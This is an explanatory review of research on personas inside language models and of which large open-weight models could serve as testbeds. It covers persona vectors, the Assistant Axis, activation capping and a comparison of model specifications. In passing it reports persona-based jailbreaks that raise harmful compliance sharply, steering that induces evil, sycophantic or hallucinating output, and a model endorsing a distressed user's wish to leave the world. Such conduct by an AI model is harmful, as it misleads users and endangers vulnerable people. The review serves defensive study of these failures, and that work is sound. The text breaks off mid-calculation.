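# Large open-weight mixture-of-experts and reasoning models as testbeds for persona research at frontier scale

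## How personas are measured inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. This writing includes the words of many kinds of people and characters, such as columnists, villains and customer-service agents, and a network that predicts their words well has in some sense learned to write as each of them. In post-training, developers then train the network on conversations until it reliably answers as one character, a helpful AI. In the research literature, a persona is a character, with its traits and manner, that a language model can play in its text. The Assistant is a chat model's default persona.

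Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turned this picture into an explicit hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them. Anthropic, which published the essay, compares this to a script in which the user's request fills the "User" turn and the model writes what the "Assistant" character would say next. If the hypothesis holds, the other characters remain available after post-training, and something in the model's internal state should differ depending on which character is speaking.

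Researchers have found such differences, mostly in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The systems people use tend to be larger and closed. The biggest open models, including those from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, fall between these two groups, and they differ from the small models in how they are built as well as in size. Whether the persona findings hold in these models is still largely unknown. Finding out requires some understanding of how personas are measured.

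### What a model computes for each token

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, usually several thousand, called the activation. Each token also has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, information from an early layer can still be there at the end.

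An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most persona research is based on the claim that certain directions in that space correspond to traits or characters.

A researcher needs the model's parameters, the values set by training, to read or change these numbers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, are usually closed, meaning that outsiders can send text and receive text back but can't download the parameters.

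Each layer contains a block that moves information between tokens and another that processes every token on its own. In a dense model, both blocks use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits the second block into many sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and selects the highest scorers. Many designs also include a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router decides. For a layer that selects two experts, the block's contribution to the residual stream looks like this:

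output = S(h) + g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h)

Here h is the token's vector, S is the shared expert, E₁ and E₂ are the two selected experts, and g₁ and g₂ are weights that the router assigns. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1, for instance, has 754 billion total and 40 billion active parameters.

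Only the highest-scoring experts process each token. If two experts compete for the last place with scores of 0.31 and 0.30, a small change to the token's vector can swap them, so that a different sub-network processes the token. This switching, which does not happen in dense models, is a concern for persona researchers.

Reasoning models raise a separate difficulty because they write a reasoning trace, addressed to themselves, before the answer. The trace often has far more tokens than the answer, and each token has its own activations. Researchers who average activations over "the response" therefore have to decide whether to include the trace, and the character in the trace may differ from the one in the answer.

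### The persona-vector recipe

Chen and colleagues published the standard method in 2025. They demonstrated it on two small dense models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Persona vectors* (2025). They focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to hallucinate (make up information), and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The method requires only a trait's name and description as input.

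*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) later restated the recipe in enough detail to follow it step by step. It works as follows.

1. Write opposing system prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. One version tells the model to show the trait, the other to avoid it.
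2. Ask the same questions under both. The questions leave the trait unnamed but give it room to appear. A favourite for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that has a lot of cash in it.
3. Have a second language model judge the responses from 0 to 100, for the trait and for coherence, and throw out those that miss the threshold on either.
4. At a chosen layer, average the residual-stream activation over the tokens of each remaining response. Then average over responses, separately for the two groups, and subtract.

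The last step gives the persona vector, the mean activation over text that shows a trait minus the mean over text that does not:

v = m₊ − m₋

Moskvoretskii and colleagues follow the original protocol and cross 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives only 100 responses per persona. Judging these responses is important because when a model ignores the instruction or answers with gibberish, its activations have nothing to do with the trait.

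A toy model with three-dimensional activations shows the arithmetic. Say two sycophantic responses survive the judge, with average activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 4). Their mean is (4, 1, 3). Two non-sycophantic responses give (0, 2, −1) and (2, 0, −1), with mean (1, 1, −1). The persona vector is the difference:

v = (4, 1, 3) − (1, 1, −1) = (3, 0, 4)

Its length, |v|, is the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5. The middle number is zero because the two groups have the same average there.

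Now take a new response with activation h = (2, 5, 1). Its projection, which measures how far the activation points along the persona vector, is

p = (h · v) / |v| = (2×3 + 5×0 + 1×4) / 5 = 2

On the same scale, the sycophantic mean scores 4.8 and the non-sycophantic mean scores −0.2, so the new response is slightly below the midpoint. The 5 in the middle of h does not affect the score. In a real model, that number might encode the response's topic or language, which the projection is meant to ignore.

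Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the toy activation becomes (3.5, 5, 3) and its projection rises from 2 to 4.5. With α = −0.5, the projection falls to −0.5. The same α can have a different effect in different models, because the residual stream can be much larger in one than in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore replace α with a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. If the typical length is 10, a fraction of 0.25 gives a push of 2.5, the same as α = 0.5 in the example. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with a much larger one requires some adjustment of this kind.

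Steering also tests whether a direction helps produce a trait or merely accompanies it. Anthropic reports that steering with the "evil" vector made models bring up unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information, so these directions do have a causal role. The projection also rises before the model starts its response, so it can be used as a warning. However, steering against bad traits that a model had picked up in further training also reduced its general ability somewhat.

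How much steering can change a model's behavior depends on what the model already does. Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits in four domains and compared unsteered responses with responses steered at α = 2.5. In Qwen3-8B, a dense model, 16 of the 19 general character traits had low scores that steering could raise. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, already scored at least 70 out of 100 and hardly moved. The average gain was about 21 points in the first group and under 4 in the second. A vector with little steering effect may therefore represent a trait the model already shows, so researchers would need to check a weak result on a large model against its baseline before concluding that the method had failed.

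The recipe can also fail at the start. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to play an evil character, it refused, so they had no positive examples to average.

### The Assistant Axis

Building a persona vector starts with a trait chosen in advance, whereas *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large set of characters. It examines how a model arranges these personas relative to one another and where the Assistant falls among them. The study is the reference case for the field and covers Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

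The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from *editor* and *gamer* to *oracle* and *hive*. Each role had five system prompts, and all roles shared the same 240 questions. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently. The model generated one response, called a rollout, for each combination of system prompt and question, for a total of 1,200 rollouts per role and 330,000 per model. Generating that many is manageable at 27 billion parameters but takes a lot of compute at a trillion. Another 1,200 rollouts, generated with neutral instructions or none, captured the default Assistant.

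A judge model then sorted the responses by how fully the model had played the role. In some, the model played the role fully and never mentioned being an AI. In others, it played the role partially, for example by answering as a lawyer after first explaining that it was a language model. In the rest, it refused or ignored the role. Lu and colleagues computed separate role vectors for full and partial performances, requiring at least ten responses for each, so one role could have two vectors. Each vector is the mean residual-stream activation over the response tokens, taken at the middle layer in most analyses.

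They used principal component analysis to find structure in several hundred such vectors. The method finds the direction along which the vectors spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. If a few of these directions account for most of the total spread, the characters differ in only a few major ways.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | Roles at the Assistant end of the first component | Roles at the far end |
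|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, trickster, bard |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | bohemian, wanderer, trickster |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | interpreter, tutor, evaluator | ghost, hermit, wraith |

Four to 19 components is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions, but the space of personas is only part of what goes on in a model. Lu and colleagues found that the components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across 18,777 Assistant responses from a chat dataset. They suspect that much of the rest concerns content and syntax.

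The count also rises with model size, but the three models come from three developers and differ in other ways too, so size may not be the cause. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) made a cleaner comparison within one model family. Using 75 social roles, it found that the first component accounted for about 53% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 46% in Qwen3-32B. If larger models spread their personas over more directions, the count for a frontier-sized model might be well above 19, though this extrapolates from too few points to carry much weight.

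Components from different models can't be compared directly, because the activation spaces of models such as Gemma and Llama have unrelated coordinates. But the models have vectors for the same roles, such as *ghost* and *consultant*. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role vector aligned with a component in each model, then correlated these role loadings between models. On the first component, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for every pair of models. The roles fall in nearly the same order in all three models, with professional, evaluating roles at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

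Agreement weakens after the first component. The second still correlates at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, where it seems to run from collective beings such as *swarm* and *hive* to individuals such as *teenager*. Gemma's second component correlates below 0.61 with either and looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic roles. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma has almost nothing in common with them. The authors put question marks beside their own labels for it. These results give little reason to think that any component but the first is general.

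The Assistant stands out on the first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme role vectors, the default Assistant lies 0.03 from the edge of that component. On the other nine leading components, it lies between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge, toward the middle of the range of roles.

Lu and colleagues therefore define the Assistant Axis without principal components, as the mean default activation minus the mean of the fully role-playing vectors. This is the same subtraction used for persona vectors, with "being the Assistant" as the trait. The axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component at the middle layer of each model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They recommend the subtraction for work on other models because the first component may not track the Assistant in all of them.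 The first component can also change with the choice of roles. *The Granularity Axis* used a different set of roles and found that the first component of Qwen3-32B, one of the same three models, follows the social scale of a role, from the individual up to the large institution.

### Where the axis comes from

The persona selection hypothesis predicts that much of this structure should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 27B by feeding the post-trained version's responses to the base version, which has had only pre-training, and repeating the analysis. The top three components of the two versions matched with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and vectors for the same role matched at above 0.99. Both versions processed identical text, so some of the match may come from the text itself.

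Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided that problem by having each unfinished model write its own examples. They studied 17 published checkpoints from the pre-training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from those early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, even though the directions kept shifting for much of the training run. These two results are fairly good evidence that post-training inherits these directions, at least in small dense models.

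Lu and colleagues also steered base models along the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The axis seems to represent helpful human professionals at first and to become associated with being an AI later.

### Steering, drift and activation capping

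Steering activations away from the Assistant end made the post-trained models more likely to adopt another persona. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose, most clearly in Llama and Gemma.

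The same direction affects safety. A persona-based jailbreak tells the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. On 1,100 such prompts, the three models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless.

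Models also move along the axis without anyone steering them, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They studied it in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the model's own nature. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position well (R², the share of variation explained, was between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted little of the change from one turn to the next (0.10). These results look more like a response to whatever the user has just written than the slow slide that "drift" suggests.

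Distance from the Assistant is only a risk factor for harmful behavior. In another experiment, the first turn gave the model a role and the second made a harmful request. The projection after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model was more harmful as a demon.

To hold models in place, Lu and colleagues devised activation capping. Ordinary steering pushes every activation, including those that need no correction. Capping sets a floor, τ, on the projection and lifts only the activations that fall below it:

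h′ = h − u · min(h · u − τ, 0)

Here u is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. Suppose that in the toy model u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the floor is 3. The activation (2, 5, 1) has a projection of 2, so the minimum is −1 and the formula adds one full u, giving (2.6, 5, 1.8), which has a projection of 3. The activation (3.5, 5, 3) has a projection of 4.5, so the minimum is 0 and the formula leaves it unchanged.

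The procedure requires choosing the height of the floor and the layers to cap. The authors tried several values of each and set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their own rollouts, which they say is also roughly where the average Assistant response lies. Capping one layer was not enough, and the best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

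With those settings, harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its public summary of the study. Both figures are relative, so a model that had complied with 80 jailbreaks in 100 would still comply with 32 after a 60% cut. The reduction also comes from the best configuration found in a search, and such results often shrink a little on new data.

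In one of the replayed conversations, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, and the model ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. When given the same user messages with capping, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

### Replications, and the models still missing

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that all three models they tested are dense and that none is a frontier model, though they used the largest their computing budget allowed. None had reasoning training in the form they tested, and they turned off thinking mode for Qwen, which can produce a reasoning trace. They ask for replications on frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models because those are closer to the products people use.

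*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) is the most thorough rerun of the pipeline so far. It covers 31 languages but uses the same dense model, Qwen3-32B. Two of its results still matter for anyone planning to work on a larger model.

The first result is that the axis can be measured with far fewer pairings. They used 30 roles and 50 questions, which makes 1,500 pairings, compared with 66,000 in the original. Their English axis still had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two separate English runs at the reduced size had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so the reduced sample matched the published axis about as closely as it matched a second run of the same size.

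Across the other 30 languages, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains only a little of this variation, since the axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. A language model produced the translations and no human checked them, which may explain some of the rest. Chinese is one of the best-represented languages online, yet its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, and the gap between its default state and its role-playing states was wider than in any other language. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen all come from Chinese developers, so an axis extracted from them in English may describe only one of the Assistants they contain. The language differences also affect capping. In every language except English, the model's default state fell below the English floor, so an English cap would alter normal responses.

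*Many Are My Names* (2026) studied the Assistant with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. The main experiments used Gemma, with a check on Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the Assistant's features had an average density of 74% in its own text and 56% when the model role-played another persona. They were mostly absent for characters in stories the model wrote. So a model asked to play a pirate keeps much of the Assistant. Because the Assistant Axis contrasts the default persona with this kind of role-play, it probably understates how far a model can move from that default.

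As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full rerun of Lu and colleagues' pipeline on a large mixture-of-experts model or a reasoning model, the architectures they asked about, though one may exist. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applied the trait recipe to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is dense and of moderate size. The closest thing to a test at scale is *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which recorded the internal states of a 94-layer Qwen3 model under 1,000 persona prompts. It recorded these states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so its vectors are not directly comparable with role vectors averaged over whole responses.

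Outsiders can study only the behaviour of closed frontier models. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied behaviour in 23 models from 10 organisations, using a judge to score how far each had moved from its usual Assistant manner after a long coding session. Several had moved substantially, and both the strong and the weak drifters included reasoning and non-reasoning models. This drift seems at odds with the Assistant Axis study, which found little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns and the study measured drift with a projection rather than a judge. *ContextEcho* also had each model continue a transcript from elsewhere. How far the 23 models would drift in long sessions of their own remains untested.

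## How close the open releases come to the closed frontier

Researchers who can't see inside closed models may be able to study large open ones instead. How good a substitute these are depends on what "frontier scale" means. People use the phrase for at least five quantities: total parameters, active parameters, residual stream width, training compute and measured capability. These tend to rise together in small dense models but not in the largest open releases, where a model can be enormous by one measure and ordinary by another.

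### Specifications of six large open models

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Residual-stream width | Pre-training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Base weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 16,384 | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 4,096 | 36T | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 7,168 | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
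| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 7,168 | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 7,168 | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 7,168 | Not on the model card | – | None on the model card |

B stands for billion, T for trillion, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The Kimi K2 row comes from Moonshot AI's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), which also lists DeepSeek-V3's parameter counts. The V4-Pro figures come from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the K3 figures from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The rest are the figures commonly quoted from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, so the two have the same size and width.

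Researchers need a model's base weights, from before chat training, to test whether a persona direction was already present or post-training created it, as Lu and colleagues did with Gemma. They can run this test on Llama 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek published benchmark scores for a base version of V4-Pro, but reading activations requires the weights.

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does per token. Kimi K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but uses slightly fewer per token. It has 384 experts per layer, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 256, but both models select only eight for each token. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many total parameters as Llama 405B but uses about a quarter as many per token.

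The width of the residual stream is the number of values in an activation, so it is also the length of a persona vector. It hardly follows size at all. Qwen3-235B has a width of 4,096, the same as Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two small models in the original persona-vector work. Kimi K3 has four times the total parameters of DeepSeek-V3 and exactly the same width, a figure that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) also gives. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the Assistant Axis study, has a width of 8,192, so it is wider than K3. (K3 and DeepSeek V4 also change how layers share the stream, which makes their widths not quite comparable with the others.)

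A wider residual stream has room for more directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√d in size, which is already tiny at a width of 4,096 (0.016) and falls to 0.012 at 7,168 and 0.008 at 16,384. Lu and colleagues needed at most 19 components to describe most of the variation among several hundred roles, so width probably doesn't limit persona research on these models.

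### Training compute

A common estimate of pre-training compute multiplies three numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when training works out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same multiplication in its table of models. For two of the models above, it gives:

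Kimi K2: 6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Kimi K2 has about two and a half times Llama's total parameters, but Moonshot trained it with roughly a thirteenth of the compute. Qwen3-235B has the fewest total parameters in the table, but it took about one and a half times as much compute as Kimi K2 because Alibaba used more than twice as many tokens. Even V4-Pro took only about a quarter of Llama's compute. Kimi K3's compute is harder to estimate without a token count. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, training would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over half of Llama's compute. Matching Llama's compute would have taken about 61 trillion tokens.

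Two models of the same size can also differ in training compute. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. This roughly doubled the estimated training compute, while the parameter count stayed about the same.

The formula leaves out post-training and part of the compute used for attention. It also counts every operation equally, although developers have learned to get more from each one. In small experiments for Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared models that used one expert in 48 with models that used one in 8, and the sparser models reached the same prediction error with 1.69 times less compute. Moonshot also claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient overall as K2.

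Test scores support this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 405B answers about half correctly, Kimi K2 answers 75.1% correctly without a reasoning trace, and K3 answers 93.5% correctly with one. Llama 405B, released in 2024, is still one of the best candidates in the table if "frontier scale" means compute, but the worst if it means capability.

### How many months behind

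Closed developers rarely publish the size of their leading models or the compute used to train them, so outsiders can directly compare open and closed models only on capability.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how long open models take to reach the scores of earlier closed ones. It had earlier estimated an average lag of three months. In May 2026 it estimated four months for models since January, with an average gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap between the best open and best closed model was down to five points on 1 September.

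The most recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177.

The lag varies by field. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly.

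Open models also trail closed ones in expert science. In Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3 beats both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 at finding information on the web (91.2 against 90.4 and 88.0 on BrowseComp). But on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scores 23.4 against their 32.3 and 28.6. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found the same pattern in a different open model, with 375 billion total parameters. That model came close to closed models at using software tools and fell short mainly in expert-level scientific reasoning.

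The headline lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But the paper also notes that private tests may underrate open models, because testers often use outside companies to host them, and some of those companies may serve a degraded version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind, with six as his median guess.

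Scores in points are harder to compare over time. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. According to Mozilla, the best open model was still three points behind the closed leader on 1 September, with closed models in the top four places and open ones in the next four. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index around early November so that laboratories could not train on most of it. Scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

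Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Developers of closed models may pass risky requests to a fallback model, and testers score the whole system. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 35. But Fable hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable's score.

The lag of three to eight months between open and closed models is short by the standards of persona research. Of the three models in the Assistant Axis study, only Qwen 3 32B is newer than Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024 and which is now two years old. The best open model is about three months behind the closed frontier, so researchers could close most of the gap between the models in published persona studies and frontier systems by using weights that anyone can already download.

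### Who still releases their largest weights

How close open releases come to the closed frontier depends on laboratories continuing to publish weights. Chinese laboratories led open releases for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Moonshot published the weights of K3 in July and those of K3.1 Pro around the start of November. Alibaba promised in July to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

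American and European developers have also released large open models. Thinking Machines Lab released the full weights of Inkling, which has 975 billion total parameters and 41 billion active parameters (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*). Nvidia and Reflection followed with open models in October, and Mistral released Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro. Mozilla also reported that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights over the summer, and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. At the end of 2026, persona researchers can therefore study large models from several developers, which matters because a result found only in Kimi may be due to Moonshot's training.

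Most of these laboratories release only the weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can find a direction for a character in such a model, but they can't trace it back to the text from which the model learned the character.

### Which measure should matter for a persona

Some persona behaviours, such as keeping up a character through hours of work or noticing that a conversation is a test, may require a capable model. If so, a weak model would not show them however many parameters it had, and the best substitute for a closed model would be the open model with the closest capability scores.

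Models with similar reasoning scores can differ considerably in factual knowledge. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and is smaller than V4-Pro, performs about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning if it can write a longer reasoning trace. But on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, the base version of V4-Flash answered 30.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the base version of V4-Pro. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the same base versions scored 86.9% and 87.5%.

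Playing a character probably draws on knowledge at least as much as on reasoning. A model can't reason out how a nineteenth-century ship's surgeon talks unless it has read something similar. If knowledge does matter this much, factual recall may predict how many characters a model can play well better than an overall capability index does, though no one seems to have tested this.

If the persona selection hypothesis is right and a model learns its characters in pre-training, a model with more pre-training should have learned more characters, in finer detail. This is a reason to compare models by pre-training compute. On this view, Llama 405B deserves more attention than its test scores alone would justify.

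Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors very early in pre-training, so coarse traits such as "evil" seem to need very little compute. More compute might sharpen the differences between similar characters, but that is a guess. Training data also differs between laboratories. Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of K2's training documents in varied styles and from different perspectives, while DeepSeek filtered out batches of auto-generated text for V4. A base model trained on a lot of machine-written prose may already have some of the Assistant's voice, which would make it harder to attribute that voice to post-training.

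Open laboratories may also be further behind in pre-training than in later stages of training. Mowshowitz thinks this is true of K3. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot makes a related argument in its technical report on the model. Open developers had improved their post-training quickly while most of their models stayed near one trillion parameters, and Moonshot expected the gap to the best closed models to widen if that continued. If characters come from pre-training, this part of the lag should worry persona researchers most, and it can't be seen in a single capability score.

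Post-training is the factor most likely to matter for the Assistant persona itself, and it can change behaviour a great deal without any change in model size. Kimi K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, yet its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with software tools, rose from 27.8 to 50.0, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*.

The newest open models get much of their post-training from reinforcement learning, in which a laboratory rewards a model for responses that score well. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then merged their abilities into one model by on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model (the student) writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists (its teachers) would have given each token. The loss for one token is

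loss = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the student's probability for a possible next token x, q(x) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. A student pays heavily for text that its teacher would almost never write. It pays much less for leaving out some of the things its teacher might write, so it could end up with a narrower range of manner than its teachers had.

Moonshot did something similar with K3. It trained teachers in three areas (general, agentic and coding work) at three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled all nine into the released model. Whether the nine teachers had the same character is unknown. Researchers could look for traces of a difference by measuring K3's default Assistant separately on chat, coding and tool-use prompts. If the resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions, a single Assistant Axis would describe the model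 poorly.

K3 also reasons before every answer and has no setting to turn this off. Lu and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of Qwen 3 32B, so their experiment can't be repeated on K3 in quite the same form.

### Training a character on purpose

Some closed laboratories also choose a character for their Assistant and train the model to have it, a step that does not depend on the number of parameters. Anthropic described doing this for Claude 3 in 2024. It listed traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and had Claude generate messages that would bring them out. Claude then wrote several responses to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings as training data.

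The published accounts of the large open models mostly describe goals other than character. Character is not among the specialist fields that DeepSeek names for V4 or the three areas that Moonshot chose for K3, though neither company claims to have listed everything it trained for. The closest example is Kimi K2, which Moonshot had judge its own open-ended responses against a written rubric. Such a rubric could easily shape a model's manner, even if Moonshot mainly wanted useful answers.

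An open model may have acquired some of its character from another model. Mowshowitz describes K3 as "somewhat distilled", which in this debate usually means trained partly on a stronger model's outputs. An Assistant trained on Claude's answers might sound like Claude in ordinary conversation, but it would not have gone through the training that made Claude answer that way, so it could behave differently in situations those answers didn't cover.

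Matching a closed model's size does not reproduce its character training. Moonshot could build a model with the same number of parameters, compute and test scores as Claude, but its Assistant persona would still depend on what Moonshot's training rewarded. Findings about how an open model represents other characters, such as a pirate or a therapist, may apply better to closed models than findings about how firmly it keeps to its default persona, because all these laboratories pre-train on much of the same public writing.

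Researchers could narrow the difference by training a character themselves. Moonshot released K2's base weights, so a well-funded group could give the same base model two different characters and see which persona measurements changed. They would have Anthropic's outline to work from, but not its data or its full list of traits.

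## Llama 3.1 405B: a very large model without experts

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and it still appears to be the largest dense model that anyone can download. Because it has no experts, a small change to a token's vector can't send the token to a different sub-network. Meta also did not train it to write a reasoning trace, so its response contains only the answer. Researchers could run the persona-vector recipe on it unchanged, and if the results differed from those in small models, neither routing nor reasoning could be the cause.

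Meta published both base and chat weights for the 405B model, and released the same family at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The family is therefore suitable for testing whether larger models spread their personas over more directions, a question the Assistant Axis study left open. Its models span a fifty-fold range of sizes and, unlike the three models in that study, come from one developer.

According to LLM Reference, a catalogue of language models, Meta fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B with 25 million synthetic examples, so some of its Assistant's manner may come from text that other models wrote.

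### Memory and arithmetic

At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes:

405 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 810 GB

A common research server has eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in total. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 GB, which in practice means two servers. Llama 70B needs only 140 GB and fits on two GPUs. Storing each parameter of the 405B model in one byte halves its weights to 405 GB, which fits on a single server, but the rounding changes the activations slightly. Averaging over many responses should remove some of that error from a persona vector, though not any part that is always in the same direction.

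Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token:

Llama 3.1 405B: 2 × (405 × 10⁹) = 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations

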